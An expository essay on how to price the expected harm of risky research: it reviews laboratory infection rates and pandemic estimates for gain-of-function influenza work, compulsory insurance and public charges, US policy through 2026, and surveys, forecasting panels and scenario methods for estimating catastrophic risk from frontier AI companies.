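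But he conceded three of Lipsitch and Inglesby's points. The factor of 10 was an assumption that needed further analysis. Vaccines were not readily available for some types of bird flu, which raised the risk modestly. And biosafety measures could not prevent someone from deliberately taking a virus out of the laboratory and releasing it. He stressed that his facility had security measures against theft, which government inspectors had audited, but he could not describe them in detail.

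### Should a laboratory pay for its class or for its own precautions?

A public body setting a charge has to decide how much of this argument to accept. It could charge every level 3 laboratory the average rate for its class, or base each laboratory's rate on its own precautions.

The average is easier to defend because it comes from recorded infections, but basing every laboratory's charge on it can be unfair. Suppose nine careful laboratories each have an infection rate of 0.05% a year and a careless one has a rate of 1.55%. Their average is 0.2%. If all ten pay for 0.2%, the careful laboratories pay four times what they should and the careless one pays about an eighth. Laboratories also have little reason to improve, because one that eliminated its own risk would lower the average, and therefore its charge, by only a tenth of that reduction.

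Some evidence suggests that laboratories at the same containment level differ in risk. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes of the SARS virus, four of them from a single level 3 laboratory in China. Another was from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, so a higher containment level does not guarantee safety.

Assigning each laboratory its own rate would reward precautions, but a laboratory cannot prove a low rate from its own accident record. When no infections have occurred, the 95% upper limit on the yearly rate can be estimated as 3 divided by the number of laboratory-years. Showing that a rate was no higher than 0.02%, a tenth of the average, would therefore take 15,000 laboratory-years without an infection. Fouchier could cite about ten years of transmission studies without a recorded infection.

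An assessor would instead have to examine the precautions, some of which are easier to check than others. Engineers can test whether a box leaks. Blood tests can show whether workers responded to a vaccine, and Fouchier reported antibody levels in his staff far above the level usually considered protective against seasonal influenza. It is much harder to check whether a tired worker will report a torn glove, or whether every exposed worker will stay in quarantine. Yet Fouchier's largest reductions in estimated risk depend on such behaviour. A cautious assessor could give credit for measured protection and use the class rate for everything else, which would also give laboratories a reason to collect the missing evidence.

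Neither side of the 2015 exchange was independent enough to certify the discount. Fouchier had funding for this research and held a patent on an influenza technique, both of which he disclosed, while Lipsitch and Inglesby had publicly supported the pause. Government inspectors are more independent, and the Rotterdam facility was inspected by the Dutch government and, every three years, by the CDC. But checking that a laboratory follows the rules does not measure how often its workers become infected. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that outsiders could not judge a laboratory's claims unless it openly reported its losses, releases and thefts. Fouchier's need to keep security measures secret limits this openness.

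### The Gryphon assessment

The NIH commissioned an independent assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a consulting firm, which completed it in 2016. Ritterson and Casagrande, who both worked on the assessment, write in *Basic Scholarship in Biosafety Is Critically Needed* (2017) that the firm had to measure absolute risk but could not find the data. Instead, it compared experiments by estimating how much more dangerous a modified virus was than the natural virus it came from, so that errors common to both would cancel.

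NSABB's *Results of the Risk and Benefit Assessments of Gain-of-Function Studies* (2016), the slides from a meeting of the government's biosecurity advisers, describes the method. The analysts multiplied the chance of an infection outside containment by the chance that an outbreak would escape local control and by the harm a global outbreak would do. They estimated the chance of infection using *fault trees*, diagrams of the mistakes and equipment failures that could combine to cause an escape. They interviewed laboratory staff to learn how often people did each kind of experiment and how much virus they used, then ran the model many times with different values.

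In the model, the infection risk from pandemic influenza at level 3 was about a tenth of that from seasonal influenza at level 2. For SARS and MERS at level 3, it was 3% and 1% of that seasonal influenza risk. These results make it plausible that strong precautions reduce infections tenfold or more, as Fouchier assumed. But they do not confirm his factor of 10, because he compared his laboratory with other level 3 laboratories, while Gryphon compared level 3 with level 2 and used different viruses at each level.

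For bird flu, greater transmissibility between people was the only change that increased the risk. A strain that spread as easily as a pandemic virus and killed at least 5% of those infected would be more dangerous than any natural strain then known. The 1918 influenza was at first ranked the most dangerous natural strain, but the ranking changed a month later. *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research* (Casagrande, 2016) explained that the 1957 virus replaced it because many people had gained some protection against the 1918 virus by catching the related 2009 one. The 1957 virus was only about a tenth as deadly as the 1918 virus but would infect more than a hundred times as many people.

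These comparisons can help a funder rank experiments, but they are not enough alone to set a charge. Casagrande gave the example of altering a seasonal influenza virus so that existing immunity no longer recognizes it. The change makes an escape from local control two to three times as likely and may cause ten times as many deaths, so the risk rises 20 to 30 times. If work with the natural virus is expected to cause one death in a thousand years, work with the altered virus might cause one in 40 years. If the natural virus work is instead expected to cause 100 deaths a year, the altered virus work might cause 2,500. Casagrande said that neither relative nor absolute figures could be interpreted properly without an agreed benchmark for work on natural viruses.

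Gryphon's draft report contained one rough absolute estimate, which Klotz (2015) recounts in *A Commentary and Analysis of Chapter 6 in Gryphon Scientific's Report*. The analysts knew of no infections over 20 years in 100 laboratories, most of which worked on seasonal influenza, but they assumed that three had occurred unreported. On that assumption, the 100 laboratories together would start a pandemic once every 750 to 5,000 years.

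That is 2 to 13 in a million per laboratory-year, well below Lipsitch and Inglesby's 0.01% to 0.1% but at least 60,000 times Fouchier's figure for his ten workers. The comparison is loose because this estimate concerns a different virus at a lower level of containment, and its count of three infections was a guess.

The draft supports Fouchier's position that the chance of a laboratory infection causing a pandemic is far below 5 to 60%. Gryphon estimated that about 2% of laboratory infections with seasonal influenza would cause a local outbreak, and that about 20% of those outbreaks would become a pandemic, for an overall chance of 0.4%. This estimate is lower partly because laboratories monitor workers' health and can isolate them, but it is still more than a hundred times Fouchier's highest estimate. Klotz thought the local outbreak step was unnecessary, and that removing it would make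 the chance about 50 times higher.

Klotz calculated 16.4 expected deaths per laboratory-year for bird flu modified to spread through the air, using Gryphon's figures for infection and spread and assuming that 5% of those infected would die. His correction for the extra step raises this to 820. The first figure is close to the 14 deaths he had obtained from Fouchier's infection rate, but this is largely a coincidence, because the infection rate here is 45 times as high and the chance of spread is one twenty-fifth as high.

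Ritterson and Casagrande report that Gryphon's analysts also found human error to be the largest source of accident risk. In one scenario, a worker was about 30 times as likely to respond wrongly to an airflow alarm as the exhaust fan was to fail. A charge based mainly on a laboratory's equipment would therefore leave out the largest part of the risk. The analysts found only one source of measured error rates from biological laboratories, which covered animal bites, and took most of the other rates from aviation and nuclear power.

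Deliberate release may matter as much as accidents, and Fouchier had admitted that his precautions could not rule it out. Gryphon estimated that if someone secretly infected a member of the public with a stolen virus only once every 50 to 200 years, the danger would match that from accidents, because the victim would have no health monitoring or isolation plan.

### What later accident records added

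In 2019, Klotz's *The Potential Pandemic Influenza Research Enterprise* re-estimated the accident rate with more years of data. It examined American select agent reports from 2003 to 2017 and counted 10 to 14 infections that nobody had detected or reported when they happened. Over 4,067 facility-years, that is a rate of 0.25 to 0.34% per facility-year, slightly above the 0.2% from the earlier records.

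Every infection Klotz counted was bacterial. If there were no relevant viral infections in all those years, the upper limit for viruses falls from 0.15% to about 0.07% per facility-year. Fouchier's argument about viruses therefore has somewhat more support than it had in 2015, though the limit is still about 700 times his estimate for a laboratory with ten workers. The reports also list releases of Newcastle disease virus, a poultry virus, but Klotz did not count these as relevant infections at level 3.

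Klotz found a much higher rate in a second set of records, 187 incident reports that laboratories sent to the NIH between 2004 and 2017. These included 13 undetected or unreported infections. He did not know how many years of work the reports covered, because some laboratories seemed to start reporting only after a serious accident. Counting each facility from its first report gives a rate of 2.8% per facility-year, and counting all of them from 2004 gives 1.6%. Both are at least five times the rate from the select agent data, and Klotz could not explain the difference. Four of the 13 infections were latent tuberculosis, which causes no illness unless it becomes active.

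He also calculated how much Fouchier's factor of 10 would reduce the risk across the field. With the lower select agent rate, 14 facilities would have a 16% chance of at least one infection in five years. If all were ten times as safe, the chance would be 1.7%. But he doubted that such a large reduction was realistic, because human error caused 67 to 79% of incidents, depending on the data source. In *Human error in high-biocontainment labs* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019), he wrote that how far training can reduce human error remains an open question.

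Klotz's new estimates were 109 expected deaths per laboratory-year for a virus about as deadly as seasonal influenza and 8,700 for one about as deadly as the 1918 strain. This 80-fold difference comes entirely from the deadliness of the virus.

Canada has more systematic data because the law requires its laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counts 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, including 361 confirmed exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine known infections, six of them caused by *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. Together, these figures suggest roughly one infection for every forty exposures, although the periods differ by a year. Most of those infected were well educated and had years of experience,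 so experience alone does not prevent accidents. It may still reduce them, since experienced people may also do most of the dangerous work.

Exposures are more useful than infections to a body that charges laboratories for their risk, because there are enough of them to compare laboratories within a few years. American records have a similar pattern. Merler and colleagues note that the eleven infections from 2004 to 2010 were among 639 reports of possible releases. But a charge based on reports could penalize a laboratory for honesty, because a careful laboratory that reports every torn glove may look worse than a careless one that reports nothing.

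No current source says how many laboratory infections go uncounted worldwide. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* says that no existing list is complete, partly because the case studies behind such lists depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. The rules for including cases can lower the count further. *Zika Virus Infection During Research Vaccine Development* reviewed published infections from 2011 to 2020 but excluded any that only a later blood test had revealed. It also describes a laboratory worker's Zika infection, which was investigated by sequencing the virus's genome. Sequencing could also help trace an infection when a worker might have caught the same disease at home. That uncertainty is a likely reason for missed infections in influenza laboratories.

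In 2017 the United States still had no standard national system for recording laboratory accidents and near misses. Ritterson and Casagrande called that year for one modelled on aviation, where crews can report mistakes without blame. The public also has limited information about how officials judge individual projects. In January 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, recommended in *High Risk Research* that the health department publish more about how it assesses and reduces the risks of this research.

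## How can an expected toll be turned into a price for research?

An official who knew the expected death toll of a laboratory-year would still have to convert it into the charge that Farquhar and colleagues wanted to add to the cost of a grant. The same three researchers had set out the idea a year earlier in *Beyond risk-benefit analysis* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and Snyder-Beattie, 2016). They wrote that any project that could cause a catastrophic accident should have an independent estimate of the expected damage, and that the project's cost should include that amount.

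Suppose two projects would do equally well at answering a question about how influenza spreads. The first uses a transmissible virus and costs $500,000, while the second uses a virus that cannot spread between people and costs $700,000. Reviewers who look only at the budgets will prefer the first. If the first project is also charged $2 million for its expected harm, its total cost rises to $2.5 million, and they will prefer the second. The charge also gives laboratories a financial reason to take precautions. If the first laboratory could halve its risk by spending $300,000, it would save $1 million in charges.

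Existing safety rules do little to create such incentives, because in many countries they mainly aim to protect laboratory workers. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that this focus suits most laboratories, whose infections have rarely spread to anyone else. But with a potential pandemic pathogen, most of the risk comes from the rare infection that does spread.

### Why price only the risk?

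Farquhar and colleagues thought the usual way to judge a risky project, estimating its risks and benefits and comparing them, was unworkable for research because the two are uncertain in different ways. Analysts can list the steps that lead from a laboratory accident to a pandemic and estimate each one, as Lipsitch and Inglesby did, but they often cannot list the possible benefits, since scientists do research partly because they don't know what they will find.

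Farquhar and colleagues give the reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus as one example. Critics complained that the scientists promised only vague future benefits. The scientists later argued that the work had helped in managing the 2009 pandemic. Farquhar and colleagues found this plausible, but nobody could have quantified that benefit beforehand. Gryphon's assessment likewise described the benefits only in words, although it gave figures for the risk of accidents.

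Farquhar and colleagues also noted that insurers already price terrorism, cyberattacks and harm to patients in clinical trials, all of which are hard to predict. Grant reviewers regularly choose between projects whose benefits are unclear. The proposal gives each group the part of the decision it has experience with.

The dispute between Fouchier and his critics makes the first half of this argument look optimistic. Farquhar and colleagues accepted that estimates would be highly uncertain, but preferred an explicit estimate to an unstated one because it shows people where they disagree and reduces the effect of poor intuitions about small probabilities. These are good reasons to publish an estimate, but a charge also requires everyone to settle on one figure.

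### From deaths to dollars

Both papers would convert deaths into money with the *value of a statistical life*, which policymakers use to put a price on small reductions in many people's risk of death. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million.

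Neither paper specifies which value per life to use. The table applies $10 million, a round number for illustration, to the two sets of estimates in the pathogen debate.

| Source of the probability | Chance of a pandemic per laboratory-year | Deaths in the pandemic | Expected deaths | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American accident records, low end | 1 in 10,000 | 20 million | 2,000 | $20 billion |
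| American accident records, high end | 1 in 1,000 | 1.6 billion | 1.6 million | $16 trillion |
| Rotterdam precautions, low end | 2.5 in a trillion | 20 million | 0.00005 | $500 |
| Rotterdam precautions, high end | 30 in a trillion | 1.6 billion | 0.048 | $480,000 |

The first two rows use the estimates of Lipsitch and Inglesby. The last two combine the same death tolls with Fouchier's probabilities for a laboratory with ten workers. The prices come from simple multiplication, and neither side published them. Fouchier also disputed the tolls, and a lower toll would reduce the price based on his probabilities in proportion. If the pandemic killed 1 million people, the lowest such price would be $25.

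A funder may be able to decide without knowing where in this range the true price lies. Suppose it would pay at most $1 million a year on top of the ordinary cost of an experiment, which is the price of 0.1 expected deaths. With a pandemic toll of 20 million, the chance of a pandemic could be no more than 1 in 200 million per laboratory-year to stay within that limit. That is one 20,000th of Lipsitch and Inglesby's lowest estimate. Even Klotz's figure of 14 expected deaths, which accepted Fouchier's infection rate, gives a price of $140 million. The funder could afford the work only if the risk were close to Fouchier's own estimate, and the charge would in practice ban it on any of the higher estimates.

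Prices this high also weaken the claim that reviewers can weigh the benefits as they always have. A panel that regularly decides whether an idea is worth $500,000 has no experience deciding whether one is worth $20 billion. It would need to estimate roughly how many lives the research might save, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

### Whose value of life?

A pandemic would kill people in rich and poor countries, and the value of a statistical life is usually lower where incomes are lower, because it depends on what people can afford to pay. Suppose a tenth of the victims lived in countries where that value is $10 million and the rest in countries where it is $1 million. The average would be $1.9 million, and the lowest price based on the accident records would fall from $20 billion to $3.8 billion.

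Lower values for deaths in poorer countries make sense when people there pay for their own protection, since a rich country's figure would make them spend more on safety than they want to. Here the laboratory's funder pays, and people in poor countries face the risk without having agreed to it, so a single value for every death is easier to defend. The choice changes the price about fivefold in this example, so it matters much less than the disputed probabilities, which differ by a factor of tens of millions.

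Farquhar and colleagues regarded such choices as a matter for the public. A public body that set the charge would answer to voters. If laboratories had to insure themselves, legislators and courts would decide how much compensation a death requires.

The value of a statistical life works best for small individual risks. Divided among the 7 billion people in Lipsitch and Inglesby's calculation, $20 billion is about $3 each, a plausible payment for accepting an extra 1 in 3.5 million chance of death. But the value is estimated from ordinary dangers that kill people separately, so it leaves out anything more people would pay to prevent a disaster in which hospitals, food supplies and governments might fail together. For such a disaster, $10 million per expected death may be too low.

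### Compulsory insurance

Farquhar and colleagues described two ways to set the price. In the first, the law would make laboratories liable for the damage from their accidents and require them to insure against it. Insurers would estimate the risk, and the grant would cover the premium.

Ordinary liability would not be enough. It failed after foot-and-mouth virus escaped from Pirbright in 2007, because prosecutors could not prove that anyone in particular had been negligent about the drains. In separate notes on compulsory insurance, Cotton-Barratt writes that most of the damage came from trade barriers, and that the damage could have been far greater, since an outbreak in 2001 had cost £8 billion. He suggests that the laboratory might have taken stricter precautions if it had known it would have to pay some of the cost.

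Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommended *strict liability*, which makes a party pay for damage even if it was not negligent. Legislators could do this by classifying the research as an inherently dangerous activity, and courts in many common law countries might already treat it that way. Under strict liability, claimants in the Pirbright case would still have had to show whose virus escaped and that it caused their losses, but not who had neglected the drains. An insurer that expected to pay those claims would have had a reason to inspect the drains before selling a policy.

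The law would also have to specify which losses count. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that it might cover damage to health and exclude lost tourism. If it also excluded losses from trade barriers, most of the damage from Pirbright would still have fallen on other people.

The proposal requires insurance because liability alone would not deter a university that could never pay for the damage from a pandemic. Many universities insure themselves, which means they plan to pay for accidents out of their own funds. This works for small accidents, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warned that a self-insured university might never examine how much liability a particular project creates.

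Insurers could not pay for a global pandemic either, so the law would have to cap their liability. Cotton-Barratt thought a cap "perhaps in the billions of dollars" would still make laboratories more careful. With a $10 billion cap and a 1 in 10,000 chance of a pandemic each year, the annual premium would be $1 million, ignoring the insurer's costs and profit. The full expected loss at 20 million deaths would be $20 billion a year. Halving the chance of an accident would halve the laboratory's premium, but switching from a virus that would kill 1.6 billion people to an equally transmissible one that would kill 20 million would not reduce it, because the damage exceeds the cap in both cases.

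For this reason, Farquhar and colleagues considered regulators essential for the most extreme risks if liability was capped, as it is under American nuclear law. They also suggested raising more money through *catastrophe bonds*, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

Farquhar and colleagues expected the profit motive to keep premiums accurate. An insurer that charged too little would risk large losses, and the company offering the lowest premium might be the one that had most underestimated the risk. Experienced insurers know about this "winner's curse" and avoid bidding too low. But for an event expected once in 10,000 years, an insurer could undercharge for decades without a claim to reveal the mistake. The market would also be small, so modelling the risk might cost more than insurers would earn from selling policies. Farquhar and colleagues suggested governments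 could subsidize the models.

Insurance can make laboratories less careful if somebody else pays for every accident. A large *excess*, the first part of each claim that the laboratory pays itself, would reduce this problem. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues added that scientists would still have strong reasons to avoid a major accident, because causing one would be terrible for them.

### A charge set by a public body

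In the second scheme, the government would commission an assessment of each kind of research, and laboratories would pay the expected cost to a central authority before starting work. This scheme would not require anyone to persuade insurers to take part or a court to decide who had caused an outbreak. The assessment would not need a cap, because the laboratory would pay for the average yearly loss instead of the whole disaster.

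The weakness of this scheme is that it relies on officials to assess the risk. Scientists who want a low charge, or campaigners who want a high one, could pressure these officials, who would not lose money by getting the figure wrong. It might also be hard to find people able to make the assessment. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues noted that Gryphon did not fully support its own figures for absolute risk.

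They suggested paying the money to the public health and disaster agencies that would have to respond to a pandemic. They left open whether one country should keep it all when most of the victims might live elsewhere.

Either scheme would make research more expensive. Both papers recommend raising the budget for the life sciences to compensate, on the grounds that governments already pay for disasters when they happen. The extra money would have to go into the general budget, because a laboratory that received its own charge back would have no reason to reduce its risk.

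### Misuse and research abroad

The two schemes differ most over deliberate misuse. If a terrorist used information from a published paper, victims would struggle to prove which paper had helped. Cotton-Barratt would hold laboratories liable only for simple, direct consequences of their work, such as the release, by accident or on purpose, of a virus they had made. A laboratory would therefore be liable if someone stole its virus and released it, but not if someone misused information it had published. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues mentioned *market-share liability*, in which courts divide the damages among all the producers of a harmful product in proportion to their sales. Laboratories don't have comparable sales, so a court would need another way to measure their shares.

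A public body could add the estimated risk of misuse to the charge. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* summarizes Gryphon's estimate that accidents in this kind of research in the United States have a 0.002 to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year. It then doubles the risk because Gryphon had found misuse to be about as serious as accidents. The lowest toll it cites for an escape of a natural influenza virus is 4 million deaths. With that toll and the lowest probability, the price for the whole American field is $800 million a year for accidents alone, or $1.6 billion with misuse included. Insurance that covered only accidents would leave out the half due to misuse.

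Neither scheme easily reaches laboratories in other countries. Farquhar and colleagues suggested that leading journals could require proof of insurance before publishing certain papers, which would affect scientists wherever they worked. Journals have not been strict about such dangers. In a 2012 survey that Farquhar and colleagues cite, none of 127 life sciences journals reported rejecting a paper on security grounds. An editor could check an insurance certificate more easily than judge how dangerous a paper is, but the rule would not affect laboratories that keep their results secret.

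### Would a charge discourage reporting?

If reporting an accident raised a laboratory's charge, its staff would have a reason to keep quiet. Other laboratories would then learn less from its mistakes, and health officials might hear of an infection too late to contain it. The problem would be serious because, as Lipsitch and Inglesby pointed out, laboratories around the world already fail to report many infections.

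Farquhar and colleagues proposed that a central assessor could ignore recent accidents, and that the law could forbid insurers to raise premiums after a report. Either rule would protect honest laboratories but remove the best evidence for telling careful laboratories from careless ones, so the charge would have to depend more on inspections and on the average risk for each kind of work.

A government can also make reporting compulsory and punish concealment. Current American rules on reporting laboratory accidents apply to research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material at NIH-supported institutions. In August 2026, NIH (2026) proposed extending them to research with biohazards in general, including natural microbes that cause human disease. Institutions would have to report any confirmed or potential laboratory-acquired infection, and any incident at biosafety level 3 or 4. Compulsory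 reporting would work well alongside a charge if hiding an accident cost more than reporting it, though inspectors would still have to find hidden accidents.

### Benefits, natural pandemics and other research

Another objection is that the charge covers the harm research may do to outsiders but not the good. Cotton-Barratt replied that governments fund research because it benefits people who don't pay for it. If they left out the risks, they would subsidize unsafe research relative to safe research.

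The benefits could still be large enough to change the decision, because pandemics also arise naturally. Suppose natural influenza pandemics kill 20 million people once every 50 years, an average of 400,000 a year. An experiment that led to a vaccine that reduced this toll by 1% would save 4,000 lives a year, more than the 2,000 expected deaths at the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range. Under the pricing proposal, reviewers would count this possibility as part of the experiment's merit and could approve the experiment despite a charge of $20 billion.

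An estimate of an experiment's benefits should count only the lives that safer research would not have saved. Lipsitch and Galvani took this condition from the Nuremberg Code, a statement of ethics for human experiments, which allows risks to life only if the benefits are great enough and cannot be achieved more safely. If a dangerous experiment would save 4,000 lives a year, but spending the same money on other vaccine research would save 3,900, the experiment's advantage is only 100 lives a year, far too few to justify 2,000 expected deaths.

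Reviewers with a fixed research budget have to make this comparison, because funding one project means giving up others. At $20 billion, a single laboratory-year would cost as much as 40,000 grants of $500,000. A reviewer can doubt that the experiment would produce more useful knowledge than 40,000 other projects without knowing how many lives it might save.

### What governments did instead

The United States chose to review projects individually, and later to ban some of them. Ritterson and Casagrande recount that the process that began with the 2014 pause ended in 2017, when the White House published guidance on potential pandemic pathogens. The guidance recommended that federal departments review proposals to create especially dangerous pathogens before funding them. In 2024, a new policy combined this review with older rules on *dual use research of concern*, legitimate work whose results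 someone could readily misuse.

An executive order of 5 May 2025 then suspended federally funded work that might count as dangerous gain-of-function research. In June, NIH (2025) announced that it would end its support for dangerous projects, including collaborations it did not fund. The policy of July 2026 replaced the 2024 rules. Wain-Hobson writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that the new policy prohibits experiments like the ferret studies that began the dispute.

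For borderline projects, the U.S. Government leaves the risk-benefit assessment to the scientist applying for the grant and a review committee at the same institution. A single federal body then reviews it, normally within 90 days. Farquhar and colleagues had wanted an independent estimate from the start, because few applicants are experts in risk.

The policy also has no numerical threshold. A project needs review if experts would expect a dangerous outcome with "non-trivial likelihood", which two experts could apply very differently. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who favour tighter regulation worried that vague wording would complicate the rules. Others objected to the ban itself. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* quotes the American Society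 for Microbiology (ASM) as warning that the policy would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks. ASM's strategy chief wanted the government to pay for safer facilities and training instead.

As of early October 2026, much of this system was not yet in place. The policy gives agencies until mid-October to set up the federal review body and until mid-November to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to establish their own committees. Those that receive federal money for the life sciences will also have to report any such research they do with private money.

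No funder appears to have ever charged a laboratory for the expected harm of its research. Farquhar and colleagues found no functioning insurance market for these risks in 2017, although insurers had shown some interest. In Britain, major funders asked applicants to consider how others might misuse their work, but relied heavily on scientists to govern themselves. Under the 2026 American policy, an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life sciences funding for up to five years, but one that follows them pays nothing for the risk that remains.

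## Can the risk of a frontier AI company be calculated in the same way?

A *frontier AI company* develops AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. To charge such a company in advance, a public body would again need the probability of a catastrophe and the harm it would do. Lipsitch and Inglesby could start from four recorded infections and the history of pandemics. No AI system has caused a disaster near the size of a pandemic, so analysts have no accident rate to start from. They rely instead on surveys, forecasting panels and written scenarios.

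### Surveys of researchers

One of the largest surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the newest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after the group removed those it had invited by mistake. They estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. In 2023, 1,321 researchers answered the same question with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

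The answers vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of the 2024 answers ranged from 1% to 25%, and that the highest was 100%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarizes a smaller survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which asked about the same kind of outcome before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg put the risk at 60 to 80%, others thought it was low, and some thought too little was known to give an estimate.

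Survey results also depend on who answers. Researchers at frontier companies are probably underrepresented in the AI Impacts survey, because their employers now publish less in the venues from which it drew its sample. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience was asked a slightly different question before the discussion began and gave a mean estimate of 50.5%. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most.

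Surveys agree better on how many researchers take the danger seriously. In the 2024 round, 51% gave a probability of at least 10%. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a share between 38% and 51% in 2023, depending on the wording. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* describes an October 2026 survey of 103 researchers in which just over four in ten gave an AI catastrophe this century a probability of at least 10%. This makes the concern hard to dismiss as a fringe view, but it doesn't show that the researchers are right. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) put the AI Impacts question to 241 language models, but their answers add no independent evidence because, as Kauk warns, they probably echo the expert surveys in their training data.

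The AI Impacts question is also hard to use for setting a price because it has no end date. A 10% risk is 0.5% a year if spread over 20 years, but 0.05% a year if spread over 200. It also combines extinction with permanent disempowerment, which people might survive, so multiplying the answer by the world's population would overstate the expected deaths.

### Forecasting panels

Panels can avoid both problems by estimating the chance of a stated number of deaths by a stated date. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports results from a panel of AI experts, members of the public and *superforecasters*, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table shows the median expert's answers.

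| AI progress up to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow: AI is a capable assistant to human workers | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid: AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The risk is about 12 times higher with rapid progress than with slow progress up to 2030, and 5 times higher over the century. Forecasters on both sides of the argument thought that fast progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective laws before one killed a tenth of humanity.

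In an earlier tournament, which Hadshar describes, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts spent June to October 2022 making and debating forecasts of catastrophic risks. The superforecasters' median probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, which is lower than the previous figure but for a worse event.

Probabilities are much higher for smaller disasters. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030 if nothing special is done to prevent it. But their examples of such an outcome included a loss of $100 billion, which is tiny compared with extinction. The median expert on the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. If that event cost $100 billion, the expected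 loss would be $62 billion, or about $2.6 billion a year. As calculated below, the expected loss from a 1% chance of extinction is hundreds of times as large, so the rarest outcomes determine nearly all of the price.

### Scenarios

Opinion polls and panels give a single number without showing which events it covers. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) argues that identifying those events is the deeper difficulty with AI. A drug regulator worried about liver damage knows what it looks like and only needs to find out how often it happens. But nobody can yet list everything that might go wrong with a frontier AI model, and an analyst can't assign a probability to an event nobody has thought of.

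Their proposal borrows from terrorism insurance. An American law requires insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. One exercise specified a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, the amount of radioactive caesium in it, the wind direction and the contaminated area. An insurer can check which buildings and workers it covers in that area and estimate the claims.

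For AI, one team would write scenarios in similar detail. A separate team of insurance underwriters would then estimate each scenario's likelihood and damage, and decision-makers would combine the results. The teams would repeat the process regularly to identify more of the possible events. Carpenter and colleagues want the writers and underwriters to work independently. One good reason is that people who write a vivid scenario may overestimate its likelihood.

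The simplest mathematical version is a *compound Poisson process*, a standard insurance model in which disasters happen at random at a steady average rate and each causes a loss of varying size:

expected yearly loss = average number of disasters a year × average loss per disaster

In an invented example of misuse, 100 people a year try to start an epidemic, and an AI model raises each one's chance of success from 1 in a million to 3 in a million. If a successful attack kills a million people on average, the model adds 100 × 2/1,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 200 expected deaths a year. Only the increase counts towards the model's risk, because some attackers might succeed without it.

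That increase is the hardest input to measure. Carpenter and colleagues cite a 2024 RAND exercise in which teams of researchers played terrorists planning a biological attack. Access to a language model made little difference to their plans. But the result applies only to the models of that time, and even a good plan is only one step towards an attack. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a computer scientist with a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a virus to assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece can ruin the whole structure.

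A detailed scenario lets an underwriter examine steps like these separately. If a scenario requires five steps, each with an even chance of success, the whole scenario has only about a 3% chance of happening, however plausible it sounds. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to curb both excessive pessimism and complacency.

Adding the scenarios together is harder. Two scenarios about terrorists using a stolen model may describe the same event, and an analyst who adds their probabilities will count it twice. The total also leaves out every scenario that nobody has written. The underwriters would be relying on judgment where they would normally use a history of claims. Their estimates would be easier to criticize than a survey answer, but not necessarily more accurate.

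### Putting a price on everyone's life

Jones (2025), in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, uses the value of a statistical life to express the cost of extinction in money. American policymakers use about $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth 1% × $10 million, or $100,000 a person. This is more than a year of American output per person, about $85,000, but it pays to protect perhaps 40 remaining years of life.

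Jones wanted to know how much society should spend on reducing the risk, which also depends on how well the spending works. His model leads to this formula:

s ÷ (1 − s) = η × δ × V

Here *s* is the share of income that people should spend on reducing the risk, and δ is the risk. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. At $10 million per life and $56,000 of consumption a year, it is about 180. η is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. If η is a cautious 0.01 and the risk is 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%, so people should spend a little under 2% of their income.

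Jones's full calculation gives a larger answer. He assumes that spending can remove at most half of the risk, and that spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year for ten years. If the initial risk is 0.5% instead of 1%, the figure falls to 8.3%. If the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it, the best amount to spend can be zero.

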